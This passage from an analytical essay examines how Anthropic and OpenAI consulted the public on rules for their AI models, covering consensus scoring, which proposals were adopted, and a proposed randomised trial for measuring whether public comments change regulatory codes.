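Huang and colleagues are unusually open about how much they decided themselves. They started the voting with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's rules. They cut the 1,127 contributions to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so. That was a reasonable decision about feasibility, but it meant the other voters never saw a request about what the product should do.

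To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. A program sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers multiplied the estimated shares of each group that agreed with a statement:

score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose the groups are the same size, and 95% of one and 60% of the other support a statement. Its score is 0.57, which is below the effective cut-off of 0.723, even though 77.5% of all participants agree with it. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

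*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The score partly addresses this objection, since a majority concentrated in one group isn't enough to pass a rule. But the score protects only minorities that the program identifies as a group. If a tenth of each group strongly objects to a rule that everyone else supports, the rule still passes with a score of 0.81.

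The researchers set the cut-off by counting 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's rules and taking the same number from the public, partly because they expected training to work better with a list of similar length. They also merged overlapping statements and rewrote them as instructions. The public's ideas entered the resulting rules fairly directly, but staff decided how many to include and how to phrase them.

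### What the comparison can establish

Since the training was otherwise identical, the differences between the models probably come from the two sets of rules, but it is less certain that they come from consulting the public. Anthropic's list repeated some ideas, using the word "harmless" six times, while the researchers had removed duplicates from the public's list. Repetition could affect training regardless of who wrote the rules. The researchers also trained only one model on each list, so they could not measure how much two models trained on the same list would differ by chance.

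A third set of rules, written from scratch by another team at Anthropic without consulting anyone, would have helped show how much of the difference came from the public. That set might also have shared only half its concepts with the original, in which case much of the difference would come from starting again.

The researchers also did not directly measure whether either model followed its rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows each principle. The results are good evidence that changing the rules can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model does what the public asked.

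### How OpenAI compared its rules with people's judgements

OpenAI asked people about specific answers instead of general rules. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

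A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would agree with people half the time. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, so it may sometimes have ranked answers by what people like rather than by what the Spec requires. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies with around 1,000 people, run while OpenAI was preparing an earlier edition, so the text may already have reflected some public input before the comparison began.

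Staff tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model suggested amendments and tested which brought the rankings closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, then used a model to check whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, a concern the automated method missed.

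OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy and product changes already under way. The higher a rule ranked in the Spec's hierarchy, the less likely they were to change it. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the study, describes three proposals.

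| Proposal | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, including content about a particular politician or party | Adopted | The old wording was open to interpretation |
| Allow more political content tailored to its audience | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI wanted more research and safeguards first |

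OpenAI adopted a change that clarified its rules but refused one that would have relaxed a limit. The new wording allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", which arguably makes more explicit the limit on tailored messages that many participants wanted to relax. Participants may have had good reasons for wanting tailored messages, but they had judged single answers and had not been asked what millions of such messages might do to an election. OpenAI could see that risk, but its own rules were also the ones under review.

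The proposal on erotica would be poor evidence of influence even if OpenAI had adopted it at once, because, according to OwnYourAI, it matched a position the company already intended to take.

OpenAI added improvements from the study to the Spec on 12 September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The same edition contained new principles for AI agents and other changes that did not come from the study, so comparing it with the previous edition would greatly overstate what participants achieved. Staff did not revise a second Spec without the study for comparison, so this is a useful case history with experimental parts rather than a controlled experiment.

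It is unclear whether the adopted wording survives in the October 2026 edition. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, adjusted some defaults and removed much of its style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, but found many small edits. A clause of one or two sentences could easily have changed without affecting that judgement.

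The refusal is based on a commitment in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which rules out using the company's models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". Mowshowitz reports that the Spec's red-line principles, including this commitment, did not change in 2026.

A clause that survives may still have little effect on users. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, gave OpenAI's gpt-4.1 an average score of 79% for following published rules and a lower score for avoiding political manipulation. That model came out before the study, so the audit does not test the new clause, but it is a reason to check a model's behaviour as well as its rules.

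### Whether people accept a decision more readily

Political scientists have run a different kind of experiment that varies what people hear about a consultation. They randomly give respondents different descriptions of how an international body reached a decision, then ask how legitimate or acceptable the decision seems. Unlike surveys of participants, these experiments can include people who have never attended a meeting, and random assignment makes the groups unlikely to have differed beforehand.

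Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, found that involving civil society made people regard international environmental policymaking as more legitimate. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, later ran a broader experiment in four countries, varying the procedures and performance of organisations dealing with economics, security and climate. Both affected approval, so an organisation can also win approval through good results, and poor results can reduce the approval its procedures earned.

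These experiments measure legitimacy and don't test whether campaigners changed the text. The finding gives sceptics some support, because an organiser that can gain approval just by announcing a consultation has less reason to make concessions. The effect may also be smaller outside a survey, where few people learn who attended the negotiations.

### Why a public panel is not a negotiation

People took part in the two companies' studies as individuals, whereas most people who try to influence internet policy represent an organisation. A trade association knows which clause will cost its members money and can raise it again with each new draft. Someone who spends an hour ranking answers has no such stake and cannot follow the text afterwards.

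Participants in the Anthropic study also did not have to bargain. On the median statement, the gap between the share of people who agreed and the share who disagreed was 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues took this low polarisation as a sign that public participation might overcome partisan divisions. That seems optimistic, because people can easily agree that a chatbot should be respectful when the rule doesn't require them to give anything up. Google and the European Writers Council would probably have agreed on that too, but they disagreed about who should check the training data.

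Both companies also kept the final say, so neither experiment tests what happens when a participant can block a text or refuse to sign it. That power seems to have mattered a great deal at the UN and in the talks on the EU code.

### A randomised trial for real consultations

A drafter could run an experiment on a real text by choosing at random which sections to open for comment first. Suppose a regulator has written a voluntary code with 60 sections. It pairs sections of similar length and importance, then tosses a coin to choose which section in each pair opens first. Those 30 sections go out for comment while staff review all 60. The regulator saves a dated revision of the whole code before opening the other 30 sections, so everyone can eventually comment on the whole code.

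The comparison uses the saved revision. Reviewers who don't know which sections were open for comment would mark every change to a substantive obligation. If staff changed obligations in 18 of the 30 open sections and 9 of the 30 closed ones, comments would appear to have raised the rate from 30% to 60%. This experiment could support that conclusion, unlike the data on US environmental rules, because sections would be opened for comment by coin toss.

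An experiment on one code would detect only a large effect. With these numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 54 percentage points, treating the sections as independent and ignoring the pairing. To detect a rise from 30% to 40% reliably, researchers would need roughly 350 sections in each group, or about a dozen codes of this size. Several regulators could agree on a common method and pool their results.

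Some comments would affect sections that were not yet open for comment. A company that learns from section 4 that it must report incidents may ask for a narrower definition in section 9. If staff make that change, the two groups will look more alike and the trial will understate the effect of commenting. The regulator could reduce this problem by putting closely connected sections in the same group and setting aside comments on closed sections until the second round. It would also need a log of private meetings, because lobbyists might approach officials about closed sections.

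The regulator should draw lots only after finishing the draft, because staff might otherwise write more cautiously in sections they expected the public to see. With a late draw, however, the trial would measure only the effect of receiving comments, not the effect of any concessions staff made in anticipation of them.

To test for unequal influence, the experiment could also randomly choose half of the open sections and have someone outside the drafting team remove the senders' names before staff read the comments. If large companies succeeded more often when staff could see their names, the names would probably be giving them an advantage. Staff might still recognise a company from its arguments, so a small difference would not rule out such an advantage.

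Such a trial would be easiest to run on soft law, or in an extra round of comments before a formal one. A US agency could not use it to avoid its duty to take comments on a proposed rule. UN negotiators would probably resist choosing at random which paragraphs to discuss first. A national ministry writing AI guidance faces fewer obstacles, and the main drawback would be a few extra weeks between the two rounds.
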